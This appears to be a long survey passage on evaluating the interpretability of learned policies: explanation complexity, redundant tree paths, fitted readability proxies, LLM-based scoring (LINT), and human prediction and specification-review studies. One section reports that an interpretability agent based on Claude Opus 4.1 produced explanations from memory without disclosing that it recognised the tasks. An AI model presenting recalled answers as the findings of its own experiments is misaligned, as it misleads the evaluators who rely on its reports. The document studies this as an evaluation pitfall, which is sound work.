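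A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known method is fast in every case for an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are even harder.

Trees do better than networks on all four questions. Linear models do better than networks on three and tie on counting, although a fast approximate count exists for linear models and probably not for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are better overall. One can find the smallest set of readings that settles a linear model's decision by ranking the readings by how much each contributes and taking them from the top, but trees have no such ranking. For example, if a linear model makes the robot brake when 3a + 2b + c is at least 3, and all three sensors detect something, then a is enough by itself to settle the decision.

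*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to the question of how many readings could change at once without changing the decision. This problem can be solved quickly for trees and linear models but is NP-complete for networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows a limit to the advantage of trees. The questions in the table cover every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur, such as a car that is both parked and moving at full speed. If the questions cover only realistic inputs, and a neural network is used to identify those inputs, that network largely determines how hard the questions are to answer, even when the model itself is a tree.

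These theorems concern the worst case as models grow, so they reveal little about a policy of a particular size. A network with four yes-or-no inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, and a list of its decisions would fit on one page. Most questions about trees can be answered quickly as a class, but nobody could read a tree with a million nodes. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they study the worst case and single decisions, and they do not present their notion of interpretability as definitive, since most definitions refer to people.

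### Paths that are longer than the reason

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the path from the top of a tree to a leaf, which people often treat as the explanation of a decision, can contain far more conditions than are needed to guarantee that decision. Suppose a robot has ten sensors and brakes if any of them detects an obstacle. Its tree tests the sensors in order, from 1 to 10, and outputs "brake" at the first detection. If only sensor 10 detects an obstacle, the path consists of nine negative readings and one positive one, but the positive reading alone is enough to make the robot brake.

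Whatever order it tests the sensors in, every tree that gives the right answer for all inputs under this rule has a path with ten conditions, one of which is enough to determine the answer. With 100 sensors, the path would have 100 conditions.

Izza and colleagues remove the unnecessary conditions as follows:

1. Drop one condition from the path.
2. Check whether the remaining conditions are now compatible with any path that leads to a different decision.
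3. If they are, put the condition back.
4. Repeat for every other condition on the path.

In the example, the only path to "don't brake" requires a negative reading from sensor 10, so the procedure can drop all nine negative readings but has to keep sensor 10's positive one. The procedure takes negligible time in practice.

Decision trees designed to be interpretable often have paths with unnecessary conditions. In examples published with methods that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths had such conditions. One path used five features when two were sufficient. In some larger trees, the unnecessary features on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

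Depth is still a fair measure of the work needed to find an action, since the reader has to follow the path to its end, but it is a poor measure of how long the reason for that action is. Someone who reads the path as the reason would conclude that the robot braked partly because sensors 1 to 9 detected nothing, and might wrongly expect it not to brake if they did detect something.

However, the shorter reason is not visible in the tree. A program has to compute it from the other paths, which weakens the claim that a tree needs no separate explanation. The procedure also guarantees only that no remaining condition can be dropped. A different set of conditions might be smaller, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for trees.

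### A proxy fitted to people's answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) derived their proxy from people's answers. They generated 1,000 random formulas and posted multiple-choice questions about them online. Half the questions asked for a formula's output, as a number or a graph. The others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value is always defined. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

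To get a score for each kind of formula, Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear model to these scores:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations, and n_o is the number of operations alone. Of these operations, n_nao are not ordinary arithmetic (sines and square roots, for example), and n_naoc is the number of times one such operation is applied directly to the result of another.

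The formula for the pole, ten times the angle plus the tipping speed, has two variables, one constant and two operations, so its score is 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 77.1. Adding a constant to the formula would lower the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of the formula would lower it by 4.1, and taking the cosine of that sine by another 8.6. A plain count of components would penalize the added constant more than the cosine, because the constant adds two components (a plus sign and a number) and the cosine adds only one.

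This is better evidence than a count that nobody has compared with people's answers, but the model explained only about half of the variation in the scores, and its average error was 26%. That error is about twice the 12.7-point difference between the pole formula and its version with a sine and a cosine. Virgolin and colleagues had only 73 data points after merging formulas with the same four counts and dropping groups with fewer than ten answers.

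The model is also unreliable for formulas unlike those in the survey, none of which had more than four variables. A weighted sum of 20 sensor readings would score 43.8, but no respondent saw a formula with nearly that many variables. The respondents came from the researchers' institutions, a Reddit forum for casual mathematics and Twitter, so they were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people.

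Virgolin and colleagues then used their score to guide an automatic search for formulas that fit data. This search generally found more accurate formulas than one that minimised size, at the same point on the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The researchers judged the formulas "arguably more interpretable" after looking at them, but did not test them with new respondents. Such testing matters most for formulas found by automatic search, because the search tends to exploit whatever the score leaves out, such as awkward constants.

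### What developers could understand

Software engineers have compared proxies with human understanding on a larger scale. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) showed 63 developers up to eight pieces of Java code each. The developers said whether they understood the code, and those who said they did answered three questions to test their understanding. The researchers also recorded how long the developers took. They compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 measures, including code length, nesting, number of branches, quality of names and the developer's experience.

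None of the 121 measures captured how well the developers understood the code. Combining the measures in statistical models helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest one reason, using four lines of code that fetch a web browser's cookies. The lines are short and the names are clear, but a developer who has never used the function `getCookie` can't tell whether it might return nothing or cause an error. Similarly, if a learned policy calls a neural network named `rescue_divers`, a reader can't tell from the name how the network will behave.

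Cognitive Complexity, a measure that counts loops and conditions and adds a penalty for nesting, is a partial exception. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) tested it against human data, and *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes it as apparently the only validated measure that tracks comprehension. The second paper says it reliably predicts how long developers need to understand code and how understandable they find it. Neither outcome measures whether they can answer questions about the code correctly.

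De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, confirmed the negative result but found such measures more promising for comparing two pieces of code. They trained models on the data of Scalabrino and colleagues and on 12,100 readability ratings from an older study. Models that judged one piece of code by itself were at most 33.4% better than naive guessing on average, and often worse. Models that predicted which of two pieces people would find easier were up to 137.8% better on average.

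De Silva and colleagues explain this result by saying that individual scores are noisy, because they depend on the person and the questions, and that a comparison hides much of this noise. Most of their data are students' ratings of short snippets, so the result applies more to how readable code seems than to what people can work out from it. If the result carries over to policies, a proxy could help a researcher choose between a tree and its pruned version, but it could not establish that either is readable.

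### A language model as the reader

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replace the human reader with a language model. Their idea is that if someone can explain a program in plain English, and someone else can rebuild the program from the explanation, then the program is interpretable. They call the resulting score LINT and compute it as follows:

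1. One copy of the model, the explainer, receives the program and a description of its programming language. It has to explain the program without jargon and without going through it line by line, but it may include numbers.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A further copy, the reconstructor, receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes a program that fits the explanation.
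4. The researchers run both programs and measure how similarly they behave.

They repeat the reconstruction five times and keep the best result. For a set of n programs,

LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, R(E(π)))

where E(π) is the explanation of program π, R is the reconstruction, and B is the similarity in behaviour. The ban on line-by-line accounts is essential. Without it, the explainer could describe a neural network by listing its weights, and the reconstructor could copy them without either copy having understood anything.

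Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 in all roles. They tested it on ten ordinary C programs, such as a prime number finder and a tic-tac-toe player, and on ten programs that do the same jobs but come from a contest for the most unreadable C code. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary programs perfectly but rebuilt none of the contest programs.

The main experiment used MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players collect resources, build bases and fight. An automatic search synthesised twenty policies, and people had written another ten in Java. Bashir and colleagues made harder versions by adding lines that have no effect on behaviour, with 10 or 23 added to the synthesised policies and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones.

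| Policies | Similarity between original and rebuilt policy | No useless code | Some | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Synthesised | Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

All the scores fall as the useless code increases, as Bashir and colleagues predicted. A synthesised policy and another picked at random from the same set chose the same action in 0.733 of states, partly because so many actions in this game consist of workers collecting resources. The scale therefore effectively starts at 0.733, which puts a score of 0.945 79% of the way up and 0.866 50% of the way up. At 0.732, the explanation was no more useful than picking another policy at random. It was worse by match results, since randomly picked policies agreed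 on 0.615 of matches and the rebuilt ones on only 0.490.

### What the score leaves out

Bashir and colleagues assume, without testing it, that useless code makes a program harder for people to understand. The assumption is plausible, but it only supports ranking programs by difficulty. It cannot establish whether 23 useless lines make a policy slightly annoying for a programmer or impossible to follow. Bashir and colleagues also contrast their encouraging results with the failure of the 121 code measures. This contrast is misleading because Scalabrino and colleagues tested their measures against developers, whereas LINT only had to match the amount of useless code, which a simple line count would also have done.

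A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Bashir and colleagues print one synthesised policy with its explanation and its reconstruction. According to the explanation, a unit should stay idle if it can't train a worker, but the policy makes units attack enemies in range. The reconstruction still contains the attack instruction, so the reconstructor must have got it from something other than the explanation's plain meaning.

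The reconstruction also gives training workers a lower priority than the original does. Bashir and colleagues explain that this made no difference in their matches because the player trains workers at the start of the game, when it cannot yet build or train anything else. If the player lost its workers later, the two programs might well act differently. As with fidelity, the score covers only the states that the test matches reach.

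Bashir and colleagues acknowledge other limits. GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the policy, and less knowledge of an unusual programming language than its users. The two halves of the table are therefore hard to compare, because GPT-4's training data included a great deal of Java, but it had only a description of the other language to work from. They also warn against training policies to get a high score, because the explainer could pass on the program in a form that people can't interpret. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

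Language models have become far better at reading code since GPT-4. A current model might recognise that the inserted lines do nothing and leave them out of its explanation. All three versions of a policy would then get nearly the same score, even though people would find them no easier to read than in 2023. The score therefore depends on which model reads the policy, and as models improve it will become a worse measure of how easily people can read policies.

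Deliberately using an old model would keep the scores spread out, but there is no reason to think that GPT-4 has trouble with the same programs as people do. It would be better to have people explain and rebuild a sample of the programs, then check whether the ones they fail on have low scores. For some purposes, the model's own score may be what matters. If a language model will screen thousands of policies before a person looks at any of them, it is worth measuring directly how well that same model can read them.

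### Readers that already know the answer

Another problem with such tests is that a language model may produce a good explanation without relying on what it was asked to read. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent ran experiments on parts of smaller language models to find out what each part does. In one task, the smaller model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched human researchers' published explanations.

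The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers across six tasks. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John task, it listed the relevant parts of the model and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised them. In other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. These problems were easy to miss because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms.

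Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its experiments by mixing the real results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall. Below 70%, the agent may have relied on memory, or it may have learned from the real results despite the shuffled ones.

The human explanations were not entirely reliable either. Researchers had described one part of a model as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in 150 new examples it gave the previous one the most attention only 42% of the time. An automatic reader that correctly disagreed with the published description would have received a lower score.

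LINT has similar weaknesses. A model given only the description "this program finds the first 100 prime numbers" can write such a program, so the perfect scores on the ordinary C programs are weak evidence. The human-written game policies came from a public GitHub collection that GPT-4 may have been trained on. But for the synthesised policies, Bashir and colleagues included a suitable control by asking GPT-4 to write a good policy for the same map without an explanation. The result resembled the originals less than any other baseline did.

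Some claims in an explanation can be checked without a person or a second language model. Haklay and colleagues reasoned that if two parts of a model do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change its output. Groupings by human experts did much better on this test than random groupings. But the test is not yet dependable. On the Mary and John task, the correlation between a grouping's score and its agreement with the experts was 0.74 for one small model but only 0.03 for another. When the policy is a program, the check can be simpler. If an explanation calls a line useless, a researcher can delete it and see whether the policy's behaviour changes.

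The most useful control would be to make a policy do something unexpected. In the Seaquest program of Emunds and colleagues, a researcher could reverse one condition so that the submarine surfaces when oxygen is high, without changing any names. A reader that follows the program will report the odd behaviour, and the program rebuilt from its explanation will reproduce it. If the rebuilt program surfaces when oxygen is low, the explanation came from general knowledge of submarines, and the same reader would probably miss a real fault of this kind in a learned policy.

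## Testing whether people can predict the policy's actions

The most direct way to test whether people can follow a policy is forward simulation, in which participants see the policy and a state and predict the action. The experimenter checks each prediction by running the policy, usually records how long the participant took, and sometimes asks how confident they are. Accuracy across many participants and states measures simulatability, the fourth link in the chain.

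### Four kinds of prediction

What participants have to do varies a lot between these experiments. *ReShap*'s copies of a LunarLander network are good examples because their inputs are named physical quantities. One branch of the printed decision tree fires the main engine if three conditions hold: the spacecraft's vertical velocity is at most −0.05 (negative values mean it is falling), its angular velocity is at most 0.02, and its vertical velocity is at most −0.1.

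The easiest task is to work out the policy's action while looking at the policy. For example, a participant who has the decision tree on the screen and reads that the vertical velocity is −0.58 and the angular velocity is −0.05 can find the action with three comparisons. This tests whether people can carry out the policy's steps, which they can do without noticing any strategy in it.

Predicting from memory is harder. The participant studies the tree, and the experimenter takes it away before asking questions. The participant then needs a summary such as "it fires the main engine when falling, unless the craft is turning too fast one way". People who supervise an agent in real time must also predict from memory, because the agent may act several times a second, too fast for them to look up each decision.

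The experimenter can also change one input and ask the participant whether the action changes. In the example, slowing the fall from 0.58 to 0.11 does not change the action. Moving the craft sideways doesn't change it either, because this branch does not test the horizontal position. A participant who has just traced the original state correctly may not have noticed that these changes have no effect.

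Questions about a whole episode, such as whether the craft will land between the flags, come closest to what a safety reviewer wants to know, but the answers depend on the physics as well as the policy. A participant could know when each engine fires in every state and still misjudge how far the craft drifts. The experimenter can remove the need to predict the physics by supplying the new state after every action, but this turns the task back into tracing.

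People who do well at tracing may do badly at the other tasks. *ReShap* also copied the LunarLander network with a logistic regression, which gives each of the four actions a score (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) and picks the action with the highest. In one of the paper's example states, where both legs are off the ground, a participant would need 24 multiplications to find the action. The scores are 0.82 for the left engine, 0.62 for the right engine, 0.50 for the main engine and −1.93 for doing nothing, so the policy fires the left engine. If the angular velocity were −0.038 instead of −0.042, it would fire the right engine. Someone with a calculator and enough patience could trace this policy perfectly without realising how close it was to doing the opposite. (The printed tree fires the main engine in the same state, so at least one of these two copies disagrees with the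 network there.)

### A tree, a list and a simplified network

Silva and colleagues tested tracing on the pole task in 2020. Fifteen people filled in an online questionnaire, predicting the actions of a decision tree, a rule list and a network in five states per policy. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were negative, such as "The model is difficult to understand", so a participant who agreed with everything would not have produced a high rating.

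The participants rated both the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with them. Both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001), even with so few people. For the times, Silva and colleagues used Friedman's test, which ranks the three policies for each participant and measures how well the rankings agree. The statistic was 26, and the maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, so nearly everyone's times were in the same order.

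The paper does not report how many of the predictions were right. The participants made 75 for each policy, but Silva and colleagues' hypotheses were about ratings and times, and they gave results only for those. A participant who glanced at the tree and guessed would have finished quickly and might well have rated the tree as easy to follow. The results therefore show that people found the tree and the list quicker and more pleasant to use, but not that they could predict what those policies do.

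It is also unclear how much of the difference in time came from practice. Each participant used all three policies, so they had the most practice when they reached the last one. Experimenters normally vary the order between participants to control for this, but the paper does not mention whether the order varied.

Silva and colleagues judged that the trained network in the comparison would frustrate people, so they replaced its weights with simpler ones to make the arithmetic easier. The network still came last despite this advantage. When the participants saw the full network after the questionnaire, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

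But the full network had no hidden layers or activation functions, so it only computed a weighted sum of the inputs for each action. Other papers present policies of this form as readable formulas. The logistic regressions in *ReShap*, for example, pick actions in the same way. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how people cope with deep networks, which would presumably be much harder to work through. It is better evidence that people dislike working through weighted sums, even with only four inputs, and this should concern anyone who calls a linear policy interpretable by construction.

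### Predicting actions from unnamed numbers

Two later studies did set out to measure accuracy. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap*, which they also co-wrote, reports a study with 50 people. Both studies used the same procedure. Participants saw states from MsPacman together with a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would take. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

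The tree does not mention ghosts, pellets or walls, because its inputs are the unnamed numbers from the image network. One of *ReShap*'s worked examples goes as follows:

1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left.
4. The leaf says action 7.

A person who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could answer this correctly, and the correct answers would have been the same if the researchers had said that the tree was for loan applications. Accuracy on this task therefore measures whether people can compare decimals and follow arrows. That is part of simulatability, but a participant with a perfect score could not say whether the agent flees from ghosts or chases them, and watching a video of the game would not help them answer the next question.

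*ReShap* unintentionally demonstrates this. It used a language model to explain individual decisions made by the trees, with instructions to translate the numerical logic into a reason specific to the game. For the decision above, the model's explanation was that the agent executed action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. The model restated the comparisons because the tree contained nothing else to explain. Both papers acknowledge that the features have lost their meaning and express hope that models that process images and text can restore it.

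The results are hard to use as evidence even about tracing. *ReShap* presents the answers to the four questions in one chart each. Its text gives no overall accuracy and does not discuss the charts, although it concludes that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The questions also do not match the printed tree. If the 50 participants used the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, their answers are not evidence about the tree whose return *ReShap* reports.

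The four questions test little of that earlier tree. The first split is on whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. It is higher in three of the questions, so they all take the right branch. In the remaining question, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. All three are below their thresholds, which leads to action 7. Qian and Zhao use the same path as their worked example, so a participant who had seen the example could have copied the answer.

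Both studies also tested only the form that was likely to do best. The researchers chose the tree partly because it had the clearest if-then rules, and left out their linear and logistic regressions to spare the participants effort. For the linear regression, one example in *ReShap* requires the following calculation:

5.68 − 0.419 × 8.85 + 0.190 × 4.40 + 0.0651 × 8.25 + 0.272 × 12.54 ≈ 6.76

The participant would then round the result to 7, which stands for action 7. Limiting the length of a questionnaire is reasonable, but the paper calls all three kinds of copy interpretable, and people tried only one. The paper lists comparing the different forms as future work.

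Both papers credit their protocol to Kohler and colleagues, but the March 2025 paper they cite had no human participants, so it has no human results to compare with the new ones.

### What accuracy has to beat

Suppose participants predict a policy's actions with 80% accuracy. Whether that is impressive depends on how well they would have done without reading the policy.

Random guessing among four actions gives 25%, but participants can often do better than that with no more effort. If the policy moves right in 70% of the test states, a participant who always answers "right" scores 70%. An experimenter can correct for this by calculating how much of the distance between the baseline b and a perfect score the participant's accuracy a has covered:

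(a − b) / (1 − b)

If accuracy is 85% and the baseline is 70%, the result is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. If an agent always takes the same action, like one of *ReShap*'s agents in MsPacman, the baseline is 100%, so the formula would divide by zero and rightly gives no result.

The simplest solution is to choose test states so that each action is the correct answer equally often. As with fidelity, the experimenter should also report accuracy for each action separately.

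Knowing the task can help participants predict actions even more than knowing the most common action. Almost anyone would expect a spacecraft that is falling fast to fire its main engine, and the LunarLander tree does so. A correct answer in that state is therefore weak evidence that the participant read the tree. The experimenter needs to know how well people predict the actions when they see the state but not the policy.

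*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment that makes this comparison. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a video of a simulated car and predicted its actions. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of the car's actions in one of four formats. The change in each person's accuracy between rounds is an estimate of how much the explanation helped. People may also improve with practice, so this design works best if some participants get no explanation in either round.

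Experimenters can also choose states in which knowledge of the task gives the wrong answer. The Mountain Car policy printed by Kohler and colleagues suits this well because it sometimes pushes against the car's motion. Participants who correctly predict such a push have almost certainly used the policy. A test with only such states would make the policy seem stranger than it is, so it makes sense to include ordinary states too and report results for the two kinds separately.

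To claim that a method improves understanding, researchers need to give people at least one alternative to read. Silva and colleagues did this by having every participant use three policies. Qian and Zhao say in their abstract that their approach substantially improves human understanding of agent behaviour, but their prediction task used a single tree, so participants' accuracy could not show an improvement.

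### Placebo explanations

Researchers can use a placebo explanation to test whether people trust an agent simply because they were given an explanation. A placebo looks like a real explanation but contains no useful information about the policy. For example, "the agent chose this action because its training led it to expect a high reward" is true of almost any action in any state. If people trust the agent just as much after reading the placebo as they do after reading the real policy, their trust did not come from anything in the policy.

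For a prediction task, a better placebo is a tree of the same size and shape from an unrelated policy. For example, one group could get the real LunarLander tree and another a tree with the same inputs but scrambled thresholds, without either group knowing which it has. The experimenter scores both groups against the real policy. If the second group does as well as the first, participants must be relying on their knowledge of landing spacecraft. If the second group follows the scrambled tree, its accuracy will fall, and most of its wrong answers will match the scrambled tree's actions.

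Controls like these are rare. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies and found that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. They argue that these gaps, together with too much reliance on measures that involve no people, have left the field with little understanding of the value of its methods.

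The number of papers is almost five times the number of human studies that Suh and colleagues found, although the two collections may cover different years and databases. Avoiding user studies is only part of the field's problem. Researchers have run hundreds of them, but many cannot show whether the explanation made a difference, which is what readers most want to know.

### Ratings are not predictions

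Asking people whether they understand a policy is much easier than finding out whether they do. Silva and colleagues included the statement "I understand the behavior represented within the model" in their questionnaire, but participants who agree with it may sincerely believe they understand the policy and still be wrong. A short tree with familiar words probably encourages that belief, as does a plausible but inaccurate explanation like the one for the Mountain Car policy.

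Researchers can measure how well participants' confidence tracks their accuracy by asking for a confidence rating with every answer, as the car experiment did on a five-point scale, and comparing the average rating for correct answers with the average for wrong ones. If the averages are 4.2 and 4.1, participants cannot tell when they have misread the policy, and a reviewer's confidence in their own reading is little evidence that it is right. Averages of 4.2 and 2.0 would be much better, even at the same accuracy, because participants would know when to check again. A single rating at the end of the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these cases.

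Ratings also combine several attitudes that can differ from one another. The survey at the end of the car experiment sensibly covered usability, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust separately. A person may find a tree very easy to use but decide, after reading it, not to trust it, which can be the best outcome for safety.

Trust is the hardest of these ratings to interpret, because more of it is not always better. *ReShap* includes a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch pairs of game clips, one played by the original network and one by the readable copy, and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's reliability. But in MsPacman the tree earned almost the same return as the network, so people who judged both agents perfectly would give them about the same rating, as would people who could not tell good play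 from bad.

To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed participants to rate an agent that plays worse. They could have used their linear regression, which earned only 64.3% of the network's return. If participants had trusted it less than the other two, the ratings would have been evidence of calibration, but if they had trusted it equally, high ratings for the tree would have meant very little.

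The trust scale for the tree itself has a related problem. Its middle option is that the model's decisions sometimes make sense and sometimes do not, which participants probably could not judge from a tree that compares feature 13 with 0.81. They may instead have rated how trustworthy a decision tree looks, how well they thought they had done on the questions, or how well the agent played in the clips.

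*ReShap* treats a short response time as a sign that the tree is efficient to interpret, but people also answer quickly when they guess or give up. Suppose people average 10 seconds per answer with 60% accuracy on one policy, and 20 seconds with 95% accuracy on another. They answer faster on the policy they understand less. Response times are easiest to interpret when the experimenter reports them next to accuracy, with separate averages for right and wrong answers.

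### Right about the policy, blind to its faults

Even a well-designed prediction test does not measure whether participants recognize the policy's mistakes, because an answer is correct whenever it matches what the policy does. In the altered Seaquest program, for example, the submarine surfaces when oxygen is high. A participant who reads the program carefully will predict this and get full marks, whether or not they notice that surfacing with full tanks is absurd. Only a participant who notices would report the fault if it turned up in a real system.

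Predicting a policy's actions well may not make people more likely to notice such faults. People tracing a policy concentrate on its thresholds and branches, which could leave them less attention for judging whether the result makes sense. If the features are unnamed, participants cannot notice the faults. To test whether participants notice faults, researchers can ask them after each prediction whether the agent should take that action. Researchers should also plant some errors in the policy and report the share that participants notice, separately from their prediction accuracy.

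People may also be able to supervise an agent without being able to predict any of its actions from the printed rules. For example, someone who knows the game well may see at once from a video that the agent is about to do something foolish. So a low score on a prediction test does not prove that people cannot supervise the agent, but it does undermine the claim that they can do so because the policy is readable.

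### Who takes part, and how many questions they answer

The participants in Qian and Zhao's study all had training in reinforcement learning, so they probably already knew how to read a decision tree. Their results would be a fair guide to how researchers cope with such trees, but a poor one to how a ship's officer or a nurse would. Online workers, by contrast, may have no experience with trees and little reason to concentrate, so a low score may underestimate what a motivated professional could do. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies in explainable AI are far removed from real users and real conditions.

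An easy improvement is to record participants' backgrounds and report accuracy for each group. *ReShap* collected people's education and their experience with reinforcement learning. The car experiment asked about education and experience with computer science and video games. It also asked whether people learn better from words or pictures, which matters when the explanations come in different formats. If only participants with a computer science background can predict a policy, the paper should claim only that programmers can read it.

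The number of participants required depends on the size of the effect. Fifteen were enough for Silva and colleagues because the differences in ratings and times were large. Differences in accuracy may be smaller. If each person answers one question about one policy, an experimenter needs about 200 people per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy at the 5% significance level. Asking each person several questions reduces this number, but not in proportion, because someone who misunderstands how to read the tree will get many questions wrong for the same reason.

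Adding participants cannot make up for asking too few questions. Suppose people misread a policy in 10% of the states it encounters, perhaps because one branch contains a confusing double negative. Four questions about randomly chosen states have a 66% chance (0.9^4) of including none of these states, in which case all participants would answer correctly, whether there were 50 of them or 5,000. With 30 random questions, the chance of including none falls to about 4%.

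Random questions, like random test episodes, can miss a branch that handles a rare situation. When the policy is a tree, the experimenter can avoid this by writing at least one question for every leaf. A tree with 32 leaves needs at least 32 questions, which one participant can answer or several can share. Writing questions for all the leaves of a 1,000-leaf tree is impractical, and the difficulty is an early sign that the tree is too large to read.

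## Testing whether people can judge, correct or learn from a policy

Someone can predict which way the pole rule will push the cart in any given state and still not know whether the cart will run off its track. To judge whether the policy is safe, they have to consider everything it might lead to from any starting position.

An agent that can move in four directions has 4^10, or about a million, possible ten-step paths. Rules exclude some of these. A single bad path among the rest is enough to show that the rules are unsafe, but a reviewer who calls them safe has to be sure that every remaining path ends well. Imagining three or four sensible paths that end well doesn't establish this, although the reviewer may think it does.

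### Judging what a specification allows

Siu and colleagues found no human tests in 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable, and then ran one themselves. They showed 62 people a small grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag. The blue agents have to reach a flag and carry it home without running into the red agents, which never move. Each question paired a starting position with a specification, a set of conditions that the blue team's plan must satisfy. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the conditions would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy them.

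A specification might require an agent to reach the flag within 20 steps, bring it home by step 30 and stay away from the red agent for the first 25 steps. This specification is unsafe, because an agent still on its way home at step 26 can run into the red agent without breaking any condition. A reader will probably approve it anyway, picturing an agent that walks to the flag and back.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

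Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid (Cohen's d = 0.82), but wrong much more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the flawed specification goes into use, while a wrong rejection creates some extra work.

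Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09), so their confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what software does, tended to score higher. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

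Unfamiliar symbols can't explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and no format led to significantly better judgements. They preferred the English text, so ratings again failed to match performance. The result for trees counts against recommending them on the grounds that people find them easy to read. Specification length made no significant difference either, but all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

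The 45% figure may be too pessimistic. A participant who sensed that something was wrong but chose the wrong one of the two "invalid" answers apparently got no credit. The task was new to everyone, and a correct answer earned 67 cents, whereas a professional reviewer would have more practice and more to lose. A policy may also be easier to check than a specification, because it usually names one action in each state, while a specification leaves the agent free to choose among many plans. But a policy's reviewer still has to consider every course of events it could lead to, and there can be many because starting positions, chance and other agents vary.

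Data from an earlier experiment support the distinction between checking one case and judging all of them. Greenman and colleagues had asked people whether one sequence of events satisfied a temporal-logic formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they found a higher success rate than in their own experiment. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the earlier participants had studied or worked with logic and chose between two answers instead of three. Even these participants had more trouble when the sequence violated the formula.

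### Making reviewers show examples

If people approve unsafe specifications because they consider too few plans, making them work through some might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, 2024) tested this with 55 people. In the study's game, an agent wins by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Participants judged whether each of ten specifications guaranteed a win.

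A control group answered directly, while the other participants first had to draw paths on the grid. They had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. In one of the two drawing groups, a program checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
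|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62 ± 13 | 20 |
| Paths without feedback | 66 ± 16 | 36 |
| Paths with feedback | 67 ± 16 | 40 |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing. They did not differ significantly from one another, even though drawing paths took about twice as long. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With scores this spread out, reliably detecting a gain of five points would require around 140 people per group, and these groups had about 15.

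In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification, so many people had misunderstood the conditions. People whose paths satisfied the specification were more likely to judge it correctly when it was valid, but more likely to judge it wrongly when it was invalid. In the invalid cases, they had treated correct examples of winning as proof that the agent would always win. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may focus people's attention on too few possibilities.

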